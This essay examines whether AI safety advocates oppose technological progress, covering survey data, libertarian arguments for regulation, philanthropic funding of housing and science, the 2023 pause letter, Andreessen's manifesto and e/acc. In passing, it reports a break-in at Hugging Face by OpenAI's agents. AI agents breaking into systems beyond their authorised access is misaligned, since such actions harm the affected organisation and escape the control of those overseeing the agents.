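These respondents hardly resemble Luddites, but someone who uses a chatbot every day can still want to ban the next generation of AI. The censuses didn't report any question on whether governments should slow or regulate AI, so they don't measure how many of these enthusiastic users would like a pause.

### Why these are not polls of safety researchers

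In the 2023 census, only 82 of the respondents who gave a profession (15.6%) worked or studied in AI. In 2024 the share was 15.4%. Even this category is too broad to isolate safety researchers, because it also includes people who make AI more capable.

The sample includes so few AI workers that we can infer almost nothing about them from the overall share of libertarians, which was 25.2% in 2023. If only 10% of AI workers were libertarians, the share among everyone else would be 28%. If 45% were, it would be about 21.5%. Both cases are entirely plausible, so the census result is consistent with either.

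The 2024 census comes closer to covering safety researchers, because it asked respondents whether they belonged to the AI alignment community. Sixty-two said yes, 75 said "sorta" and 123 said no. Those who said yes might work in the field or just read about it. Even if all 62 were a random sample of researchers, a share near 27% would have a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, avoided the problem by surveying alignment researchers directly.

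The EA Survey has the same limitation, because effective altruists also work on poverty, disease and animal welfare, and the minority who work in AI safety may differ politically from the rest. Rethink Priorities adds that the movement's true composition is unknown, so nobody can check whether the survey represents it. The organization suspects that less engaged members are less likely to answer.

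None of the published write-ups of these surveys compares the politics of people who are worried about AI with those of people who aren't. The data for such a comparison exist, because about 5,500 people each year let Astral Codex Ten publish their answers to a survey that asks about both politics and existential risk from AI.

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* used that material to compare the blog's readers with the American public. Its author, who runs the LessWrong census, warns that AI wrote much of the code for the analysis. On a chart of worry about AI, the readers looked less worried than the public, which puzzled the author until he checked the wording. The question in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, was about AI taking over many jobs, while Astral Codex Ten's was about existential risk, and a person can be very worried about one but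 not the other. The political chart was no more reliable, since it converted the blog's ten-point scale to the other survey's seven-point scale.

### Why some libertarians want AI regulated

About a quarter of LessWrong survey respondents call themselves libertarians, and several of the best-known advocates of strict limits on AI share their suspicion of the state. Yudkowsky, for example, complained in 2008 about deaths from the slow approval of medicines. People sometimes see a contradiction in criticizing regulators for delaying useful drugs while trusting them with AI.

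Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between risking one's own life and risking everyone else's. A libertarian who accepts this distinction can consistently believe that patients should be free to try untested drugs and that an AI company should be stopped.

Libertarians usually prefer lawsuits to regulators for dealing with harm to others, because the threat of paying damages makes a company careful without officials telling it how to work. This fails when the possible damage is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $20 billion from a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, fifty times the profit. But the company can't lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and the project still looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but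 no insurer could pay for this one. If the accident is human extinction, nobody will be left to sue, so someone has to stop the project beforehand to prevent it.

A libertarian who rejects AI regulation can accept all of this and still object that governments are dangerous too. Large firms could use the rules to keep out competitors, and temporary restrictions could become permanent. A government that decides who may build powerful AI could also keep the most powerful systems for itself. This would worry many LessWrong readers, since 61% of those who answered in 2024 wanted power more dispersed and only 8% wanted it more centralised. Supporters of regulation can reply that an unregulated race may also leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else. They can also ask for rules that apply only to a handful of the largest projects.

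Whether someone supports regulation depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. A person who puts the risk at one in five may accept a very intrusive new government agency, but would have little reason to accept any new agency if they put it at one in a million. Libertarians start with a stronger presumption against regulation, so it takes a higher estimate of the risk to persuade them than to persuade a social democrat.

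### How choosing advocates can create a false pattern

In a LessWrong discussion of this subject, one participant claimed that libertarians who called for AI regulation tended to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances than others who did. Another replied that this could be an example of Berkson's bias. When people enter a sample because of either of two traits, or a combination of both, the traits may look related in the sample even if they are unrelated in the population.

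Imagine 200 libertarians and 200 other people. In each group, 100 are pessimistic about AI and 100 are optimistic, so there is no connection between politics and pessimism. Now suppose that these people call for regulation at different rates:

| Group | Pessimists calling for regulation | Optimists calling for regulation | Pessimists as a share of the group's advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 89% |
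| Others | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |

Among the advocates, 89% of the libertarians were pessimists, compared with 60% of the others. The whole difference comes from which optimists became advocates. Most optimistic libertarians stayed out of advocacy because they saw no reason to overcome their dislike of regulation, while many of the other optimists were happy to support some rules as a precaution. Someone who met only the advocates might wrongly conclude that libertarian ideas make people gloomy about AI.

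The participant who had made the claim agreed that this was plausible, but thought libertarians were more pessimistic even among people who weren't calling for regulation. If so, Berkson's bias explains only part of the pattern. The public Astral Codex Ten data could be used to test this, because it includes people who want AI regulated and people who don't. But if some people read the blog because they worry about AI and others because they like its politics, the same bias could create a misleading correlation among its readers.

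The same bias may affect attitudes to technology. A moderate worry about jobs may be enough to persuade people who dislike technology that AI should be slowed. People who love technology will usually ask for a slowdown only if they think AI could kill everyone. Among people who want AI slowed, those who love technology most would then tend to make the most frightening predictions, even if there is no such connection among people in general. A critic who takes those predictions as a sign that the speaker hates technology could therefore be mistaking an enthusiast for an opponent.

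## 2015 to 2026: money and lobbying for housing, growth and science

Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has also paid for a lot of lobbying to get more things built. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It began funding both AI safety and housing campaigns in 2015, eight years before Andreessen's manifesto, so the early housing grants can't have been a reply to him.

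### Homes, science and a $120 million fund

The case for the housing grants was economic. Local laws often forbid dense new housing in high-wage cities such as New York and San Francisco, which raises rents and keeps people away from better jobs. Open Philanthropy thought few donors were working on this in the public interest rather than lobbying for particular developments. Its *Urban Institute — Land Use Convening* records an early, small grant of $97,865, made in September 2015 to a research organisation in Washington.

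Later grants went to activists. The California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund, which goes to court over barriers to building in the San Francisco Bay Area, received $340,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund — General Support (2019)*. California YIMBY, which lobbies for statewide reform, received $8.1 million from Open Philanthropy: $500,000 when it was new, a further $2 million listed in Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)*, $2.6 million in 2021, and then $3 million.

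Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) reports that the funder had spent almost $27 million on housing reform since 2015 and at least another $20 million on speeding up science and technology since 2021. Some of the science and technology money went to founding the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants fewer constraints on innovation and has helped the National Science Foundation test ways of funding riskier research.

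The new fund, launched in March 2025, promised at least $120 million over three years for the same two causes and some related ones. Good Ventures committed $60 million and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also contributed. The fund's areas now include clean energy infrastructure and clinical trials, according to Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki lists an early grant of $1.1 million to Convergent Research, which sets up large scientific projects with fixed technical goals. An Open Philanthropy grants list includes another early grant, of $500,000, to a group that wants to reform building codes.

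The Abundance and Growth Fund's staff defend growth in terms that most techno-optimists would accept. Their *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* says that economic growth and technology let people live longer and healthier lives, and that people who live through fast, widely shared growth come to see the world as less zero-sum. The fund's launch announcement cites an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns $14.40 to society. It also blames regulation, "even well-intentioned" regulation, for creating scarcity and slowing progress. Accelerationists make the same complaint about proposals to regulate AI. Coefficient Giving can consistently accept that complaint about zoning and reject it about AI only if it thinks AI could do far more harm than new housing.

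Alexander Berger, who made the early housing grants and is now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Open Philanthropy was the first major funder of the YIMBY movement. He credits its grantees with leading the campaigns for New York's "City of Yes" rezoning and for SB 79, a California housing law. New York's planning department expects City of Yes to produce 80,000 more homes over 15 years. Funders have an incentive to claim victories, and many other people worked on both reforms, but the donors' aims matter more here than whether their money caused the reforms.

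By 2026 some critics on the left thought the donors were far too pro-building. Pitta and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An Abundance of Influence*, describe YIMBY technology donors who took over San Francisco politics and now aim to do the same in the rest of the country. Atrios (2026), in *Abundantly Clear*, quotes an American Prospect report on leaked fundraising documents, which claimed that three billionaires were giving the abundance movement $260 million a year, including $40 million from Moskovitz. The $40 million figure looks doubtful, because the whole Abundance and Growth Fund averages that much a year and Good Ventures pledged only half of it. The documents may have included other donors' money in Moskovitz's total. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026), written by a producer of the movement's annual conference, attributes a much lower estimate to The American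 Prospect, in the tens of millions a year.

### Why a housing grant says little about AI researchers

The best reason not to read too much into the grants is that Berger, who built up the housing programme, was at first something of a sceptic about AI safety. His letter also says that he spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and American policy. He was glad that colleagues were working on AI risk, but initially doubted that their work was as important or as tractable as they believed. His support for housing therefore doesn't show what those colleagues thought about it.

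Coefficient Giving also chooses housing grants by a method that has little to do with AI. Armlovich (2026), in *Housing reforms we want to help fund*, explains that a grant should produce about 1,000 units of benefit per dollar spent, where one unit is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar given to a person living on $10,000 counts ten times as much as a dollar given to a person living on $100,000. Armlovich's model justifies spending about $470 for each additional home that a grant is expected to produce in six expensive metropolitan areas, which implies that each home is worth about 470,000 units. A $1 million grant would have to produce about 2,100 homes that would not otherwise have been built.

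The bar is so high because the housing money could instead pay for things like HIV treatment that foreign aid cuts have disrupted. Someone who thought technology had mostly made life worse could still fund housing on these grounds if they believed high rents kept people poor. The science grants are better evidence of a favorable view of technology, because they are meant to produce more of it.

By July 2026 Coefficient Giving had hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress to lead both its American AI policy work and the Abundance and Growth Fund. Someone in that job has to decide whether making it easier to build power plants is still a good idea when many of the customers will be AI data centres. The appointment suggests that Coefficient Giving doesn't think enthusiasm for growth disqualifies someone from working on AI policy. But the two causes don't receive equal funding. Technical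 AI safety alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before and about four times the growth fund's yearly average.

A donor may sincerely support both AI safety and the abundance movement, but the people who take the money may not. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The grant does not depend on what Redwood's researchers think of nuclear power. Safety groups are now waiting for AI companies to go public and make potential donors rich, and Breakthrough Journal hopes that some of the same fortunes will go to the abundance movement. If they do, people who got rich from AI will fund both causes, but that will show very little about the politics of anyone they fund.

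A leading funder of AI safety has spent a decade funding efforts to remove obstacles to building. These grants refute one version of the anti-technology charge, that the field depends on donors who want less of everything.

### Politicians and writers who want both

Scott Wiener wrote bills for both causes as a California state senator from San Francisco. SB 35 (2017) made cities that were behind on their housing targets approve qualifying projects without the usual discretionary review. His first two bills to legalise apartment buildings near public transport failed, but the governor signed the third, SB 79, on 10 October 2025. Eleven days earlier, the governor had signed SB 53, Wiener's bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed Wiener's stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

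Wiener's record shows that a legislator can want fewer rules for one industry and more for another. It is weaker evidence about the AI safety community, because he is a politician whose constituents pay some of the highest rents in America. It is also not fully independent of Open Philanthropy's grants. California YIMBY used Open Philanthropy money to campaign for his housing bills, and the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had also received Open Philanthropy funding.

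Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to the community's centre. He writes a long weekly newsletter on AI and thinks that advanced systems may well kill everyone. In 2022 he founded Balsa Research to work on neglected reforms of American policy. Its first target was the Jones Act of 1920, which makes shipping between American ports expensive by requiring the ships to be built, owned and crewed by Americans. Mowshowitz also wanted Balsa to work on housing and on the environmental reviews that delay construction. Balsa is good evidence of his own beliefs, because he was not balancing a grant-maker's portfolio and he chose these causes a year before the quarrel with Andreessen.

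Scott Alexander, who also writes about AI risk, runs a small grants programme. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* begins with a project to find new targets for antibiotics. In 2023 he argued that building more homes in a city could raise prices there by making the city more attractive, even while it lowered them elsewhere. Most YIMBYs dispute that local prices would rise, but his argument is not a reason to stop building.

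Prominent AI safety people who campaign against housing or economic growth are much harder to find. The AI Now Institute attacks the abundance agenda as "a very convenient tool for big AI", but it studies the power of AI companies and is not part of the AI safety community as this report uses the term.

*Democratising Risk* (2021) is a closer counter-example. In it, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both scholars of existential risk, criticised their own field for its "techno-utopian approach". They objected that its leading figures treated technological advance as close to inevitable and gave too little thought to slowing or stopping dangerous technologies. They did not argue against growth, but their paper shows that the founders' enthusiasm for technology had opponents inside the field. Some of Coefficient Giving's other work also involves restraint. It works to reduce the risk from mirror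 bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists worried about these bacteria want nobody to create them. The list of things to forbid is still very short compared with the list of technologies that Coefficient Giving pays to speed up, though a critic could say it is growing.

### Progress studies and its quarrel with effective altruism

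Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed progress studies in July 2019, in an essay for The Atlantic called *We Need a New Science of Progress*. They complained that no discipline tried to explain why some places, periods and institutions had produced so many more useful discoveries than others. Economists, historians and others each studied part of the problem. Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would combine their work and, like medicine, try to improve matters as well as understand them.

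The field soon had its own writers and organisations, many with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy supported The Roots of Progress in its early days, and Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute — Annual Conference* lists another $100,000 in April 2025 for a conference where AI was one of the themes. Collison in turn contributed to the Abundance and Growth Fund, which Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance* connects to effective altruism through Good Ventures. The fund's staff include Dylan Matthews, who used to write for Vox's section inspired by effective altruism. Saloni Dattani, a co-founder of the progress magazine Works in Progress, volunteers for the fund part-time.

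Despite these ties, the two movements disagreed early on about whether speeding up growth or reducing existential risk was more important. Cowen had argued for growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Small differences in growth compound, so after a century an economy growing at 2% a year is 2.7 times the size of one that started equal and grew at 1%. Cowen's case was that if future people matter as much as present ones, faster growth will help them more than almost anything else a government does.

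Effective altruists who followed Bostrom replied that a richer future is worth nothing if humanity doesn't survive to see it. Part of the disagreement was about how long the future would be. With a billion-year future and an 80% chance of reaching it, Bostrom's reasoning supports a fifty-year pause that raises that chance by more than one in 25 million. Cowen doubted that civilisation would last anywhere near that long. If it lasts only another 700 years, the pause has to raise the chance by about six percentage points to be justified, and far fewer precautions would justify the delay they cause.

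They also disagreed about whether growth makes the world safer. Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, asked effective altruists in 2021 to help him find the crux of the dispute. He regards safety as a product of progress, citing vaccines and fire codes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, partly supports this view. In its economic model, people spend more on safety as they become richer, because extra consumption adds less and less to their lives while their lives become more worth protecting. Risk rises at first and then falls, and faster growth can get humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

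This argument works if the danger depends on how much time passes, but not if it comes from particular discoveries. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. If faster growth halves the period to 50 years, the chance rises to 78%. But if the danger comes from 50 discoveries that humanity will eventually make, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival is again about 61%, and making the discoveries in half the time doesn't improve it. Faster growth could even lower the chance if people need the time between discoveries to prepare. For anyone who thinks AI is a discovery of this kind, faster growth in general can't replace caution about AI.

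In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy, who then ran Open Philanthropy's grants for innovation policy, examined whether his own programme might be doing harm. He weighed the gains in health and income from faster science against the possibility that it would help someone engineer a pandemic. If he ignored the small chance that such a pandemic would end civilisation, the expected returns were strongly positive. If he included it, the answer depended on how much he valued the distant future and on whose forecasts he used, since experts and practised forecasters gave very different odds. He kept making the grants, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving put him permanently in charge of the larger budget (*Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund*).

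## 2015 to 2024: how AI safety came to be called anti-progress

The charge that AI safety is anti-progress dates from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. That December, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and asked the public to vote for the worst. ITIF (2015) called the nominees cases of "neo-Luddism in action". The following January, ITIF (2016) announced that AI "alarmists" had won with 27% of the vote. The other nominees included a group fighting genetically modified food, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and states that had outlawed red-light cameras.

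Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were the most famous of the alarmists. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected that talk of "summoning the demon" would scare policymakers and the public into supporting less research. That is a charge of slowing progress by accident, whatever Musk thinks of other technologies. But the award's name suggested a broader opposition to technology, and so did some of Atkinson's own remarks. WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) quotes him on "neo-Luddites" who opposed things ranging from genetically modified organisms to new internet apps. Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* reports that the main winners for 2014 were the states that had stopped Tesla, Musk's company, from selling cars directly to customers.

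Atkinson's fear looks misplaced, since investment in AI grew enormously over the next decade, although nobody knows how much it would have grown without the warnings. ITIF was complaining about speeches, whereas in 2023 some of the people giving the warnings asked for a halt.

### The pause letter and the TIME essay

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Musk, the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executive of Stability AI, which was itself building AI models.

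The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter said they didn't want to pause AI development in general and that humanity could have a flourishing future with AI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) added that the pause would affect very few developers and no products already on the market.

Parts of the letter did sound like a more general distrust of technology. It asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", which is a worry about AI that works as intended. It also said that nobody should develop powerful AI until they were confident that its effects would be positive. Very few inventors could have met that standard. The inventors of the car, for example, did not know what it would do to cities.

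The institute's best precedent for a pause was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming most of the work, and biotechnology flourished afterwards. But a footnote to the letter gives other examples of technologies that society has paused, including human cloning and heritable changes to human genes, both of which many countries still forbid. These precedents could be used to argue either that an AI pause would end after six months or that it would last longer.

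In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he hadn't signed the letter because it asked for too little. He had once planned to evade AI regulation, but he now wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted to shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

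Yudkowsky had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, which VICE reported under the blunt headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. He also wrote that he might allow AI that solved only biological problems and never learned to talk or plan, though he would drop that exception at once if it complicated the ban. This suggests that he did not object to computers helping science but was prepared to lose much of that help.

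Effective altruists argued about the essay in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on their forum that quoted extracts from it. One commenter, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone with an estimate that low, but thought it made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance above 99%. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. A fourth feared losing the goodwill of people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world.

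### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen answered in June with *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The June essay contains most of his arguments about AI, while his October manifesto treats AI as one part of a general defence of technology.

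Marc Andreessen starts from the premise that intelligence is behind almost every improvement in human life, from medicine to construction, and that AI will give people much more of it. In October 2023, he concluded in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that delaying AI kills people, and he called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that people blocked could have prevented them.

Suppose Andreessen is right about the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But if a year's delay also reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people now alive by more than 0.075 percentage points, the expected number of deaths would fall. If AI could prevent every death, the reduction would have to be more than 0.75 points. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't rely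 on Bostrom's assumptions about the value of settling space. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on another of his premises, that AI poses no such danger or that delay wouldn't reduce it.

Andreessen argues that AI won't kill everyone because it is mathematics and code, which people own and control. Living things evolved to fight for survival and AI didn't, so he calls it a "category error" to expect AI to want anything, let alone to want people dead. But a chess program has no desires either, and it still beats people who want to win. Whether a more capable system could defeat human efforts to control it depends on what it does, and may not depend on whether it has feelings. Andreessen also asks what observation would prove the warnings false. This is a fair question, since some warnings are too vague for anything to count against them, but he doesn't say what would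 prove his own view false.

He adds that new technologies have always caused moral panics, and that people once feared electric lighting, cars and radio. He concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. This concession matters because some old warnings were right, and a history that left them out would make any new warning look false. Doctors, for example, were right to worry about asbestos and leaded petrol when companies were wrongly reassuring the public.

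Andreessen also questions the motives of the people giving the warnings. As SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he divides them into sincere "Baptists" and opportunistic "Bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition, when religious campaigners wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and smugglers got rich from the ban. His modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis, which he says the big banks captured and used to grow bigger. He expects AI regulation to give a few large companies a cartel in the same way.

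This is the most plausible part of Andreessen's essay, but he then stretches it to cover safety researchers, who he says "are paid to be doomers". Unlike a smuggler, who profits only if the ban passes, a researcher with a grant can draw a salary whether or not it does. By Andreessen's standard, we should also discount his own claims, because his firm invests in AI companies. Earlier in the essay, he wrote that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

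His last argument is that a ban would be tyrannical and useless. Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, so he thinks enforcement would require a world government that monitored every computer. He also thinks China would win the race and export its methods of surveillance. He overstates the difficulty of enforcement, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But Yudkowsky's falling cap partly supports his argument. As algorithms improve, dangerous training needs fewer chips, so a ban that starts with a dozen data centres would have to cover more ordinary computing each decade.

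Andreessen accepts that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI. He would prosecute them under existing laws, though this would be impossible if an attack destroyed the courts. He would also use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, developed a similar preference for defence into d/acc.

### Yglesias's reply

For much of 2023, Matthew Yglesias kept abandoning drafts of an article about what he called the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" because he couldn't find anyone who believed it. The fallacy is to notice that technology has been enormously good for humanity overall and infer that each new technology is good. When the manifesto came out, he wrote the article in his newsletter, Slow Boring.

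He deliberately chooses counterexamples that are easy to accept. Chemists have made fentanyl much cheaper to produce over the past decade, and he is confident that techno-optimists in San Francisco, annoyed by open drug use downtown, would agree that this was bad. He considers drying herbs and making matches useful discoveries, but the cigarette a mistake. He agrees with Andreessen that campaigners in the 1970s did terrible damage to nuclear power, but he still doesn't want shops to sell nuclear weapons or power companies to flush their waste down the toilet. He says that if aliens with advanced technology were arriving tomorrow, people would rightly be both excited and frightened.

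Yglesias's logic is sound, but it shows only that AI could be one of the bad technologies. He says he isn't qualified to judge whether the AI companies will build superintelligence. Andreessen could drop the claim that every technology is good and still argue that technology's past record creates a strong presumption in favour of a new technology, and that opponents should need evidence to overcome it.

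Yglesias's examples are also a poor guide to AI policy because people could see the harm before restricting the product. Governments had decades of data on lung cancer when they raised cigarette taxes. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI before the harm occurs because he thinks nobody will be around to correct a fatal mistake. Anyone defending this position has to show that people can identify a catastrophic technology in advance, and the fentanyl example doesn't show that.

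One of Yglesias's readers objected that techno-optimists don't believe all progress is good, but distrust the activists and officials who would decide which progress to allow. This is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacked, and being right about the fallacy would not answer it.

### Effective accelerationism and the word "decel"

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter with an announcement that read like a joke. RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) dates the announcement to May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced the movement to a mostly confused and partly enthusiastic audience. Timnit Gebru, who also criticizes AI safety, called its adherents "absolutely bonkers". The name is a play on effective altruism, and the movement took off in 2023, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*.

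Several well-known people in technology took an interest, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their online names. The October manifesto lists Beff Jezos first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. Forbes later revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google X and then started a computing company called Extropic. The company's name and some of the movement's philosophy recall the extropians, on whose mailing list Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued 25 years earlier. Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism* quotes the movement's founders as hoping to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms", an idea that would have appealed to Yudkowsky as a teenager.

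The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* observes that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than about what it wanted, and that its main adversaries were AI safety and effective altruism. E/acc supporters called people in both movements "doomers" and "decels". "Decel" implies that people want either to speed up all technology or to slow it all down. The word can't describe someone who wants to build reactors faster but train giant AI models more slowly, so critics who use it will count that person as an opponent of reactors too.

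The investor Joe Lonsdale similarly grouped AI safety with degrowth in 2023, when he introduced Verdon's movement in episode 76 of his podcast as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to produce and consume less, and most of them would presumably be appalled by Yudkowsky's wish for humanity to settle other galaxies. Andreessen's manifesto makes the same mistake. It lists "existential risk" and "de-growth" as names for a single campaign, but the future it describes, with abundant energy, tens of billions of people and settlement in space, is very close to the one Bostrom described in 2003.

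Andreessen also got some of the field's vocabulary wrong. In June he wrote that people worried about extinction used the term "AI safety", while people worried about hate speech and misinformation used "AI alignment". But researchers worried about extinction had been calling their work "alignment" for years. The confusion let him present their work as a branch of social media censorship, which many of his readers already disliked.

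The critics were right that some prominent people wanted AI to stop for a very long time, and they had reason to worry about permanent stagnation. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several examples. According to the post, the philosopher Toby Ord thought humanity should go through a "long reflection" before it takes up irreversible projects such as AGI, and his colleague William MacAskill suggested that this might last a million years.

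But others on the same forum opposed even a short pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that research on making AI safe is almost inseparable from research on making it more capable. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and they worked on theory, philosophical debate and toy problems. A pause could leave them in a similar position. The claim that AI safety researchers wanted to stop AI was therefore true in 2023 of some of the field's most famous figures, but not of the field as a whole.

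Andreessen's accusation that his opponents were "already calling for physical violence" also contained some truth, since airstrikes are violent. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* admits that a treaty putting the most powerful chips under international supervision would rely on force, but distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying the law from attacks by individuals. Most people accept this distinction for other laws, but Andreessen didn't mention it.

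### Nuclear power, environmental review and modified crops

The charge persuaded many people who could see that it was exaggerated. James Pethokoukis, who wrote a book on how to bring about the future that science fiction promised, told Andreessen in a conversation whose transcript he published that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. People like him know of many cases in which safety arguments stopped a useful technology.

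Both sides cite nuclear power more than any other case. According to Yglesias, Western countries made a mistake in the 1970s. Oil was suddenly expensive and people were starting to worry about coal smoke, but activists got governments to regulate nuclear plants so heavily that they no longer made economic sense. Some leaders of that movement didn't want the energy problem solved. Amory Lovins said it would be "a little short of disastrous" to discover clean, cheap and abundant energy, because of what people would do with it. France built reactors anyway and now gets most of its electricity from them.

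Regulation was only one cause of the decline of American nuclear power. After 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and companies cancelled dozens of reactor orders even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the decline still led to a great many deaths, because by common estimates coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, even counting Chernobyl. Those deaths were harder to see than reactor accidents, since nobody could trace a particular death from bronchitis to a reactor that wasn't built. Regulators get blamed for approving a dangerous plant but usually not for blocking a safe one. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, even if its founders were fond of technology.

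Andreessen claims that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent" large-scale civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and air pollution was one of its first targets. The principle is, roughly, that people should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. Its weakness is that blocking a technology can also cause serious harm, such as the harm from coal smoke when people burn coal in place of using nuclear power.

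By contrast, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 only required American agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents learned to sue over whatever the studies left out, so agencies wrote longer ones. The White House's environmental council found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Some of the delayed projects were wind farms and power lines for clean energy. A law that requires only paperwork can therefore stop a lot of building, and several proposals for AI require mainly paperwork.

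Golden rice is the clearest example among genetically modified crops. It contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A, and vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice around 2000, the Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024 after a challenge by Greenpeace and local farmers. Early versions had technical faults, so activists didn't cause the whole delay. Still, after more than twenty years, researchers had found no sign that the rice harmed anyone who ate it.

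These cases should worry supporters of AI regulation, because they show that a sincere safety movement can do great harm, and that the harm may last for decades after the original fear has faded. But they don't show that every such movement is mistaken. The nuclear case includes a success, since governments have restricted the spread of weapons technology for over half a century and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. One effective altruist defended the TIME essay on these grounds, saying that Yudkowsky was merely being frank about what it would mean to treat advanced AI like nuclear proliferation. The case for restricting AI therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a nuclear reactor or a nuclear bomb, and a system that can do many kinds of work may resemble both.

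### The OpenAI board and SB 1047

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the movement for the dismissal, and e/acc supporters treated the dismissal as an attempted coup by decels.

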